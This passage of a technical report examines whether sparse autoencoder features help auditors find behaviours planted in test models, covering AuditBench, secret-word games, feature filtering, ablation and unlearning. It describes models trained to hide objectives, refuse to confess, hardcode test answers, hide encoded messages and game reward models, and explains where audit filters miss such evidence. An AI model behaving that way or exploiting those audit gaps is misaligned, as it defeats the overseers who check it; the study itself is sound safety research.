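2. At each token, it keeps the 50 features that fire most strongly.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reads the labels of those features and discards the ones it considers low-level or syntactic. This is the semantic filter.
4. Haiku then scores each token from 0 to 1 according to whether its remaining features share a specific theme. The tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. This is the coherence filter.

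Some filtering is unavoidable. If each question is 40 tokens long, including the text that introduces the model, step 2 produces 100,000 labels. At ten tokens per label, the agent would have to read a million tokens before asking its first question.

Step 2 ranks features by strength, with no weighting for density, so in the earlier example the feature for sentence endings would again rank above the one for an unusual topic. If enough strong, frequent features fire on a token, a weaker one falls outside the top 50 and is dropped before its label reaches Haiku. The semantic filter can later remove the frequent features, but it can't restore the one they displaced.

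The coherence filter keeps or removes all of a token's features together, so it can remove relevant ones. For example, 12 features might remain at a token after step 3, two of them about skipping an approval and the other ten unrelated to one another. The token would probably score below 0.4, and the filter would remove all 12. The filter favours subjects that activate many related features at once, so it is suited to detecting a topic that dominates a model's activations, but not a brief representation of breaking a rule.

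### How the coherence threshold was chosen

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 after testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on 12 of their test models. At each threshold, another language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the features at each remaining token would help an auditor who did not know it. Lower thresholds let through too much noise, and higher ones left too few tokens.

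All of these runs used the semantic filter, including the one with a coherence threshold of 0, where the coherence filter had no effect. The sweep therefore can't show whether the semantic filter helped, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe no test without it.

The choice of models is a further limitation. The 12 models covered only six of the 14 behaviours:

- withholding information from users who might harm animals
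- deferring to users who are wrong
- defending the dignity of inanimate objects
- favouring Russia's geopolitical interests
- expressing scepticism about AI regulation
- inventing citations about AI safety

Most of these behaviours have a topic that a feature could represent, such as animals, Russia or regulation. The tuning set had no behaviour that consists mainly of a change in tone, a kind of code or an encoded message, though the full collection contains all three. The sweep therefore could not show whether such behaviours need a different threshold or no semantic filter.

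Stricter filters also raise the measure, up to a point, because it appears to be the share of remaining tokens whose features count as strong evidence. Suppose ten tokens out of 100 are useful, and a filter drops 60 tokens, including four of the useful ones. The share rises from 10% to 15% despite the loss. This may well be a good trade for an agent that will examine only a limited number of tokens, unless the four lost tokens held the only sign of the behaviour.

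### Surface features can be evidence

For the gender test, the instructions from Cywiński and colleagues rank gendered pronouns first among the features to keep. AuditBench instructs Haiku to discard features for single words, so Haiku would probably discard a feature for "she". In a model that secretly assumes its user is a woman, that feature could be the best evidence of the assumption.

The AuditBench instructions also tell Haiku to be very aggressive and, "when in doubt, exclude". The things to discard include punctuation and formatting, single words and parts of words, code syntax, generic writing patterns, and generic assistant behaviour such as explaining limitations. The coherence filter's instructions add the model's identity, capabilities and communication style to the themes that should count against a token.

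Several of the planted behaviours might show up in these places. The table lists four of them with the rules that could remove the evidence. The last two columns are inference, because Sheshadri and colleagues do not report which features the filters removed from these models.

| Planted behaviour | Features that might show it | Rules that could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on | Exclamation marks, an enthusiastic tone | Punctuation; assistant's style of communication |
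| Hides messages about AI welfare, written as ASCII codes (numbers that stand for letters), in what it thinks is synthetic data | Runs of digits, unusual formatting | Formatting; single words and parts of words |
| Hardcodes the answers to tests for impossible programming problems | Code that compares an input with a fixed value | Code syntax; technical terminology in general |
| Subtly promotes itself | The model's own name, claims about what it can do | Model identity; capabilities |

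The instructions make an exception for features about goals and strategic behaviour, and for any "concerning, surprising, or unexpected patterns", all of which Haiku should keep. But it is hard to see how Haiku could apply the last part to surface features. An exclamation mark is not surprising in itself, but it would be if the same model used to answer the same question without one. Haiku receives the labels for one token at a time, so it cannot make that comparison.

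In practice, the filters let through some features that their wording seemed to exclude. On the models trained to hardcode tests, the tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Haiku might have discarded it for concerning either code or format, but it passed both filters. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of using the feature to check for hardcoded answers. Features about AI governance and regulation also survived in a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, although the coherence filter is supposed to reject features that treat AI systems as objects.

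These two cases show that the filters can keep relevant features, but not how often they do. The results include only the features that reached the agent, not any that Haiku discarded.

For some of these behaviours, the choice of text may also be a bigger obstacle than the filters. The tool reads activations only on its 50 fixed questions, nearly all about the model itself. A model that gets peppier over a long conversation has little chance to do so when answering a single question, and the model with the encoded messages writes them only when it believes it is producing synthetic data. The programming feature suggests that training can leave traces on unrelated questions, but for a behaviour with a narrow trigger, an auditor would probably gain more from choosing better text than from loosening the filter.

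### The filter reads labels, not features

A filter based on labels makes mistakes when the labels are wrong. Haiku will keep a feature that fires on the word "wait" if its label is "backtracking", and will discard a feature that does follow backtracking if its label is "the word 'wait'". The AuditBench instructions also exclude features without a meaningful description, so a feature that nobody managed to label never reaches the agent.

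Label errors do more damage when semantic features are rare. Suppose 172 of 1,000 features are semantic, the share that Wang and colleagues found in a standard SAE, and the filter correctly labels 90% of the semantic features and 90% of the others. It keeps 155 semantic features and 83 others, so about a third of what it keeps is not semantic. At 80% accuracy, it keeps 138 semantic features and 166 others, so more than half of what it keeps is not semantic. The filter keeps most of the semantic features in both cases, so the more visible problem is that a large part of the filtered list looks meaningful but is not.

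Balasubramanian and Feizi provide some evidence on how far a label can be trusted. They used ten concepts, such as references to JSON (a data format) in programming, from an existing benchmark that takes each concept from the label of an SAE feature. On average, the labeled feature fired more strongly on a text with the concept than on one without it about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A direction built from example sentences written by an AI agent did so 89% of the time, so the activations contained information about the concepts that the features missed.

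A low figure does not prove that the label is wrong, because the feature could also miss cases that fit the label. The test used the feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, including the user's instruction, so a single stray firing could count against it. The test also covered only ten concepts. Still, the features did poorly on a task defined by their own labels, and an auditor who picks features by label has no better starting point.

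Labels can also mislead in an audit because training a secret or behaviour into a model may change when a feature fires. Cywiński and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used public SAEs for the models they started from, so the labels describe how features behaved before that training. The label "customer service phrases", for example, could have been accurate then, but after training the feature might also fire when the model is about to flatter someone. A filter based on labels would treat the feature as it did before.

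Besides using written labels, Cywiński and colleagues described each feature by the tokens whose representations were most similar to its direction. Overall, they found the tokens more useful to the auditor than the labels, which tended to be broader and varied in quality. But the secrets the auditor had to uncover were mostly single words or simple attributes, which suit a list of tokens. A preference for Russia's interests would be harder to infer from such a list.

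### Frequent features do real work

Density weighting is based on the idea that a feature that fires nearly everywhere tells us little, though Cywiński and colleagues call such features only potentially uninformative. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that these dense features are more than by-products of SAE training. Among those they studied, some track position in the text, some mark parts of speech, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. When they removed the directions of the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE, few new dense features appeared, which suggests that the features come from the model rather than from the way SAEs are trained.

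The model may use a feature that isn't useful to an auditor, and features for position or parts of speech will usually be irrelevant. But a feature that fires often can be relevant when a planted behaviour is always active. For example, one AuditBench behaviour is to flatter the user in every conversation, so a feature for praise would fire in nearly every reply from that model. Whether density weighting would hide that feature depends on where the densities come from.

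Suppose the feature fires on 0.05% of tokens in ordinary text and on 30% of tokens in the flattering model's replies. Its weight is 7.6 if the auditor measures density on ordinary text, but only 1.2 if the auditor measures it on the flattering model's own conversations. In the second case, the feature falls down the list because the behaviour is constant. Densities should therefore come from a model without the behaviour, ideally on the same sort of conversations. Figures from a public database meet only the first condition by default.

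The hard limit at 1% is riskier than the weighting in this respect. With density weighting, a frequent feature can still make the list if it fires strongly enough, but the hard limit excludes it regardless of strength as long as enough rare features are active. For example, a feature for apologetic tone could plausibly have a density above 1% in chatbot text. If a model started to apologise far more strongly than before, the feature's weighted score would rise, but the hard limit might still keep it off the list.

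### Comparing with a baseline model

An auditor who has a version of the model from before the training in question can avoid much of this. Instead of asking which features look meaningful, they can ask which ones have changed. Here are four invented features on the same question:

| Feature | Strength in baseline | Strength in audited model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence endings | 12 | 12 | 0 |
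| Start of the assistant's reply | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Topic of the question | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 1 | 6 | +5 |

A semantic filter would keep the question's topic, which the auditor already knows, and discard the exclamation marks. Ranking features by change does the opposite. It also removes the generic assistant features that the AuditBench filter is designed to exclude, unless they have become stronger in the model.

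As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor features from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These features either didn't improve the auditor's guesses or made them worse, except in the case of the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control is worth running for any filter, because a language model can often produce a plausible theory from a list of suggestive labels, and a theory that it also produces from the original model's features isn't evidence.

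There are two ways to compare the models, and they can give different answers. One is to run the SAE on both models' activations and subtract the feature strengths. The other is to subtract the activations first and run the SAE on the difference, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did in one version of their tests. Suppose a feature fires only when its reading exceeds 1, and its strength is then the reading minus 1. If the reading is 3 in the baseline and 3.8 in the audited model, the first method gives strengths of 2 and 2.8, a change of 0.8. The second method gives a reading of 0.8, which is below 1, so the feature does not fire. Balasubramanian and Feizi still found a slight advantage for the SAE when they used differences, perhaps because subtraction removes so much of what the two models share.

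Comparing a model with a baseline does not separate the behaviour from the side effects of training. Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their test models with the original and found that the test models sometimes invented facts about themselves, such as their number of parameters, or drifted off topic. Features connected with these side effects would also show a change. Both models must also get identical text, including the introduction that gives the model its name, or features for the name will rank highest.

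Outside auditors often have no earlier version of a model to compare with, but they can compare the model with itself. To check whether it becomes more peppy over a conversation, they could ask similar questions in the first and tenth turns and measure each feature's strength in the two replies. To check whether it treats one group of users differently, they could change only what the user says about their employer. These comparisons require some idea of what to vary, so they are better for checking a suspicion than for a first look.

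### Keeping what the filter removes

Whether or not there is a baseline, an auditor can easily save the discarded features along with the rule that removed each one. Reading a random sample of them gives a rough estimate of how much the filter loses. If the auditor reads 60 and finds nothing relevant, the share of relevant features among the discarded ones is probably below 5%. That is reassuring about the filter in general, but less so for any one audit, since 5% of 10,000 discarded features is still 500, and a single feature might be the one that matters. With a baseline, it is better to sort the discarded features by how much they changed and read the most changed first.

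The filter can also be less severe if the list starts out shorter. The 100,000 labels in the earlier estimate contain many repeats, because the same feature may fire on hundreds of tokens. Listing each feature once, with its average strength and the number of tokens it fired on, would shorten the list without discarding any features. Cywiński and colleagues argue that trouble with long lists is a limitation of their small auditor, and that a more capable model or a person could easily do the sorting. That seems even more plausible for current models, which can read far longer texts than a 4-billion-parameter model can.

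The missing test of the semantic filter would be easy to run because Sheshadri and colleagues have released the test models and the code. One could produce feature lists with the filter on and off for the models that show growing pep, encoded messages, hardcoded tests or self-promotion, then have the same judge look for evidence of each behaviour. The texts should give each model an opportunity to show its behaviour, such as a long conversation for pep or an impossible programming problem for hardcoding. The test should count the useful tokens that remain after filtering as well as their share of the total, because a filter can raise that share even while removing useful tokens.

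## What happens when features are removed from the model itself?

Unlike filtering, which changes only what an auditor reads, ablation changes the running model, so removing the wrong feature can alter the model's behavior. People ablate features to find out what they do, to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong signal, or to make a model behave as though certain information had been removed.

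### Ablation step by step

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the activation x for a token.
2. Run the SAE on x to get the feature strengths z and the rebuilt activation x̂. Keep the remainder e = x − x̂, which is the part that the SAE failed to rebuild.
3. Set the chosen strength zᵢ to zero and run the decoder again.
4. Add e back, pass the result to the next layer and let the model continue.

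Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Without step 4, the model would continue from an imperfect copy of its activation, and its output would change even if nobody had removed a feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the remainder held 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Leaving it out of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

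The drawback of adding the remainder back is that editing the features doesn't change anything in it. Suppose an activation has 5 units along a direction for gender, and the SAE's features account for 4 of them. Ablating all of those features leaves 1 unit in the remainder, so a classifier that can detect half a unit can still identify the person's gender.

The remainder can be large. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, measured it at the last token of translation prompts. Its length was 4% to 10% of the activation's length in Gemma 3 4B, 27% to 55% in Qwen3.5-9B, and 45% to 74% in Llama 3.1 8B.

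What the remainder contains seems to matter. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) usually add it back. They leave it out of one test, in which they edit features to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing which language people speak there. Adding the remainder back lowered the scores on this test, possibly because it still contained information about France. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also marks remainders as causally relevant in its diagrams of how a classifier tells professions apart.

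Feature edits can fail even when the remainder is small. Qian and Scherrer took Gemma 3 4B prompts that asked for a translation into a language other than English, and replaced the last token's activation at one layer with one from prompts that asked for English. This switched between 76% and 97% of the outputs to English. When they instead ablated features for the requested language and added features for English, the share of English outputs stayed at its usual 0% to 5%. At the layers where replacing the activation had worked, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the change in the activation. The rest could have been in the remainder or spread thinly over many other features.

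### Side effects on other features

Removing one feature also affects others whose directions overlap with it. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing 4 units of the first lowers the reading along the second by 2 units.

Suppose the activation is 4d₁ + 3d₂. The reading along d₂ is 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. Ablating the first feature lowers it to 3, which is the second feature's true strength. Even if we regard this as only removing interference, the model will stop responding if it learned to respond when this reading exceeds 4.

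The damage is clearer when the SAE's direction is wrong. Suppose the model represents backtracking and the word "wait" with perpendicular directions, but the SAE has learned a blended backtracking feature with a cosine of 0.5 to "wait". Ablating 4 units of that feature subtracts 2 units of "wait", even on a token where "wait" was absent. The activation there then has −2 units of "wait", a value the model may never have encountered in training.

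Ablation can also fail because of feature absorption. Removing a general feature has no effect on tokens where a more specific feature has replaced it.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used ablation in a method called SHIFT to correct a classifier that had learned an unintended cue. They tested it on short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

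They trained a simple classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, then looked for the features that it relied on. Ablating each feature separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect from the feature's strength and the slope of the classifier's loss. If a feature has strength 4 and the loss rises by 0.5 for each extra unit, setting it to zero should lower the loss by about 2. (They used a more accurate version that measures the slope at several strengths.)

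This gave 67 features. A person read the texts that activated each one and the tokens it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The researchers ablated all 55.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
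|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close to this, and after retraining it did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. The retraining is a good test of the removal because it used the original training set, where gender still predicted every label. If gender had been easy to recover from the remainder or from other features, the retrained classifier would probably have relied on it again.

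A surface feature can be worth keeping in SHIFT, as in filtering for an auditor. For example, a feature for the word "patients" is useful evidence that someone is a nurse.

If the person choosing which features to remove leaves in one for gender, some of the bias remains. If they remove the feature for "patients", the classifier loses evidence about profession and may do worse on nurses, particularly male ones. Retraining can make up for some of the loss, but it can also restore the bias if enough information about gender is left.

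Nobody can tell from the training set which mistake the person has made, because every professor in it is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that relies on gender looks perfect on this set, and removing gender correctly may even lower its accuracy there. Marks and colleagues could tell that their choices were good because they had the balanced set. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has such a set, so the user has to trust the person's judgement.

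### A benchmark based on the same idea

Karvonen and colleagues turned this experiment into an automatic test, spurious correlation removal. It replaces the person's judgement with a rule that ablates a fixed number of the features most associated with the unwanted signal. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − biased accuracy)

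By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Published SAEs do much worse on the automatic test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on each of four, with these average scores:

| SAE | 10 features removed | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
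| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 features | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 features | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Human judgement may explain part of the gap. But SHIFT also removed features at several points in every layer of its model, while each of these SAEs covers only one layer.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. The original design with an L1 penalty did worst, and Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, most designs got worse while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. A likely reason is that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so removing a fixed number of them leaves more of the concept intact. But removing more features did not close the gap, and Matryoshka SAEs had no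 such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

Chanin advises against using the test at all. On artificial data with known directions, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when the test removed ten features. When it removed 50 or more, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. For some SAEs, the score also fell as training continued. The test does detect a broken dictionary. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions so that each feature had the wrong one, the score fell from 0.21 to about zero. The score is therefore reasonable evidence that an SAE isolates something, but a poor way to compare SAEs.

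### Turning features down instead of off

Setting a feature to zero removes everything it contributes, including to other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues compared this with a gentler method, which multiplies a feature's strength by one minus the probability that this strength came from the target class. For example, if the target class is sport and a strength of 10 has a 60% probability of coming from it, the method lowers the strength to 4.

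They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the others. They also measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a large rise means that the edit has damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Fereidouni and colleagues report these results for Gemma 2 2B:

| What they edited | Method | Selectivity, news topics (points) | Rise in perplexity | Selectivity, parts of speech (points) | Rise in perplexity |
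|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own activations | Zero | 9.6 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 22.9 |
| Model's own activations | Turn down | 34.7 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 0.6 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Zero | 60.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.7 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Turn down | 60.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 0.3 |

On news topics, the two methods were equally selective with the SAE, but zeroing raised perplexity about 20 times as much. On parts of speech, zeroing hurt the other classes as much as the target. This is probably because the researchers zeroed the features that were most active on the target class, and some features are highly active on every class. In a smaller SAE for the same model, about 18% of the features in the top-80 lists for the four parts of speech appeared in all four lists.

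Across all the datasets, zeroing SAE features was more selective than zeroing entries of the model's own activations in only 19 of 40 comparisons. With the gentler method, the SAE was more selective in 38 of 40. The benefit of using an SAE therefore depends heavily on the removal method. However, the gentler method needs labelled examples of the target and of every class to protect, so it is little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

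### Making a model act as if it had forgotten

Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping everything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy proposed using SAE features for this in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues built a test on their method. The test compares how often each feature fires on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles, and discards features that fire too often on Wikipedia. From the rest, it selects those that fire most often on the biology texts and sets them to a negative value whenever they would have fired.

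Setting a feature to a negative value is a much stronger intervention than ablation. If a feature has strength 3, ablation moves the activation 3 units, while setting the feature to −20 moves it 23 units. The larger change also shifts the reading along a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the feature's direction by 11.5 units.

The selection rule can also pick the wrong features because, as described earlier, two sets of texts can differ in more than their subject. If the biology texts were mostly research papers, features for academic style would rank highly too, and pushing them negative could harm the model's answers about physics or law.

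A good result is a large drop in accuracy on questions about dangerous biology with little change on exam questions in other subjects. On this test, the oldest SAE design did about as well as newer ones. The comparison is narrow because Gemma 2 2B could answer enough questions on only one of the existing unlearning tests. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that strongly altering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others, so a low score on dangerous biology doesn't show that the SAE has isolated the knowledge. The edit also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the edit gets the knowledge back.

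Some newer work uses features to decide what a model should unlearn, instead of editing the features every time the model runs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for models that control robots. It finds features that recur when the robot behaves unreliably and targets them for unlearning. The finished model might not need an SAE, but it would still unlearn the wrong thing if the wrong feature were chosen.

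General exam questions can miss damage to knowledge closely related to what was removed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after fine-tuning to make it forget Harry Potter. Its automated search found almost no differences on questions about the model's persona or on a test of truthfulness. But when completing sentences about people and other named things, the edited model more often left blanks, got roles wrong or made things up. The effect was mild, and the fine-tuning didn't use an SAE, but the same check would suit feature-based unlearning. For dangerous biology, the most closely related questions would be about ordinary medicine.

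### Features that read and features that write

Farrell and colleagues' rule selects features by what activates them, as do most of the methods in this report. But a feature that activates when a model reads about a topic may contribute little when the model writes about it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they used its weights to list the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. They then calculated two scores:

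- The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.
- The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model write a token from the list. They gave the model the words "In my experience," and added ten times the strength of the most active feature. For the top-ranked token on the list, they calculated (1 − r/V) × p, where p is its probability, r its rank among all tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in this number.

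Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, while those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. A feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers strengthened it a lot, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of zero, and strengthening it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

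Suppose an auditor wants to stop a model from flattering its users, and looks for features that activate on flattering text. Ablating those features might make the model worse at detecting flattery in a user's message without changing how much it flatters.

Arad and colleagues report that steering works two to three times better without the low-output features, but that figure compares their results with scores from an earlier study. In their own tests, filtering raised the average score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer (from 0.29 to 0.55) and 1.2 in another (from 0.39 to 0.47). Dropping a feature also seems to drop its concept from the average, so the remaining concepts may have been easier.

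They also tested adding features, not removing them. An early feature with a low output score can still affect the answer through later layers without promoting any particular word, so it isn't necessarily safe to remove. SHIFT avoids this problem by choosing features according to their estimated effect on the classifier. Measuring the effect is also better than relying on a single ranking by activity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features ranked highest by activity statistics were not the best choice for steering, and that features with similar directions often worked about as well. This suggests that ablating only the top feature may leave several similar features in place.

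### Telling a correct removal from a wrong one

A change in behaviour after an ablation can have several causes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A newly trained classifier still finds the concept in the edited activations | Part of it is in other features or in the remainder |
| A new classifier can't find it, but the behaviour continues | The model gets the information from other tokens or layers, or never used it |
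| Removing random features changes the behaviour just as much | The edit disrupted the model in general |
| The average improves but one group gets worse | The edit also removed something relevant |
| Answers on closely related subjects get worse | The features covered more than the target |

The first check needs a *new* classifier, because an old one can fail even if the edit has only moved the information somewhere that classifier doesn't use. Spurious correlation removal doesn't include this check. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, the biased classifier is left unchanged after the ablation, so the test measures whether that classifier stops using gender, but not whether the gender information is gone.

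The random control should remove as much as the real edit does. Qian and Scherrer ran such a control in another part of their translation study. They again copied activations from prompts asking for English into prompts asking for another language, but first removed the features specific to each prompt, which they expected to be noise. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, the English translations scored 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than when they copied the whole activation. This gain came from which features they removed rather than how much they removed. Removing the same amount from random active features gave much worse translations, and rescaling the edited activation to its original length made no difference.

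Removing the prompt-specific features at layer 17 made the translations 3.6 points worse, and removing them at layer 28 made the translations 18.5 points worse. From layer 17 on, these features carried the content of the sentence that the model was translating.

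## Do sparse features help auditors find planted behaviours?

Sparse features need to reveal behaviours that an auditor didn't already suspect. Nobody can measure how often they do this on an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of what the model has learned. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a test model without telling the auditor what it is, then compare the auditor's answer with the planted behaviour.

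A fair test needs a model that shows the planted behaviour but doesn't describe it when asked, since otherwise auditors could succeed with any tool. It also needs a comparison group of auditors who can only chat with the model. Many planted behaviours are visible in ordinary replies, so a high success rate is evidence that the tool helps only if auditors without it do worse.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

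Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four human teams investigated a model without knowing what it had learned. Its hidden objective was to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. Three teams found the objective.

The fourth team had no access to the model's internals, so it couldn't have used an SAE. This fits the idea that internal access helps, but four teams are too few to show it. If the teams also had other tools, the number that succeeded can't show how much SAEs contributed. People can't repeat an investigation once they have learned the answer, so later studies mostly use AI auditors, which can run the same investigation many times with different tools.

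### Secret words

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game called Taboo. Each copy had its own secret word, such as "smile", and gave hints but never said the word, even if the player guessed it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

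A model that gives good hints about smiling probably represents "smile" internally. To look for this representation, Cywiński and colleagues ran an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 32 while the model replied. They converted each of the features with the highest average strength into a word. In the "smile" model, a feature for "smile" fired strongly on several tokens, although the model never wrote the word.

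They also tried the logit lens, a method that treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one and reads off the tokens it would predict. Each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Models where at least one attempt succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
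| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, best guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, best five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, best five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The SAE did better than asking the model, but worse than a language model that just read the hints. Its 55% is also less impressive than it looks, because five guesses on each of ten attempts allow up to 50 different words per model.

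Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on the success of guessing the secret from hints, because a model with a real hidden objective would not produce them. That seems right, but it also limits what the game can show about SAEs. Finding the secret in the activations doesn't demonstrate that an auditor needs to look there when the replies already reveal it.

### Three kinds of secret

In the same group's later study, which used density weighting, a small language model had to guess a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction from a single exchange, with or without extra information. Some prompts were ordinary requests, and the replies could contain clues. Others were direct demands for the secret, which the model answering them mostly refused.

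| What the auditor received | Word, ordinary | Word, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 52 | 50 |
| Labels of SAE features | 62 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 85 | 87 |
| Tokens closest to SAE features | 85 | 3 | 35 | 42 | 58 | 61 |
| Tokens closest to the activation itself | 85 | 3 | 49 | 52 | 56 | 58 |
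| Best prompting method | not tested | 7 | not tested | 97 | not tested | 98 |

The figures for words and gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The figures for instructions are scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction.

SAE features helped auditors in most settings, sometimes a lot. On ordinary prompts, they doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word. But Cywiński and colleagues did equally well on these prompts without an SAE, by listing the tokens whose representations were closest to the activation itself. On the encoded instruction, this simpler method beat the SAE.

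SAEs did best when the secret was the user's gender. Feature labels raised success from about 50% to more than 85%, and no other method that read activations came close. However, this result relied on the label filter described earlier, which an auditor can use only if they already know that the secret is a gender.

When the prompts demanded the secret, the best prompting method found nearly all the genders and instructions, but no method found the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to reveal its word without representing it at that moment. An SAE would then find no trace of the word, because it can only describe what is active on the text that the auditor gives the model.

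Irrelevant features can also make auditors less accurate. In the control, the auditor received tokens from the original model's features, and its success at finding the word on ordinary prompts fell from 42% to 9%, even though it could still read the same hints. It apparently relied more on the token list than on the conversation.

These experiments allowed only one exchange per guess. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets in a longer conversation, without any special method.

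### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, much more freedom. It could hold any number of conversations until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

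All the models in the main test are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four of them, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted it in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had the behaviour.

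With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best prompting tool raised this to 58.0%, and the next two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In all three, a second language model writes many varied inputs and returns all of the target's responses at once. When the agent wrote the inputs itself, the same prompting techniques gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Four other tools also read or changed activations, and the average for all five depended on the training:

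- On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models trained on conversations, with the same training against confessing, it stayed at about 34%.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, it was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower than with chat alone.

The best prompting tool's lead also came mainly from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The hardest group of models was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone.

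These figures come from a corrected set of models. In the first version, a mistake in the training data taught some models to write the user's next message after their own reply. In a targeted test, one model did this in 66.3% of responses before retraining and 0.6% after. The scoring counts only the behaviour that the researchers planted, so an auditor who correctly reported this one would have been marked wrong.

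### Where SAEs made a difference

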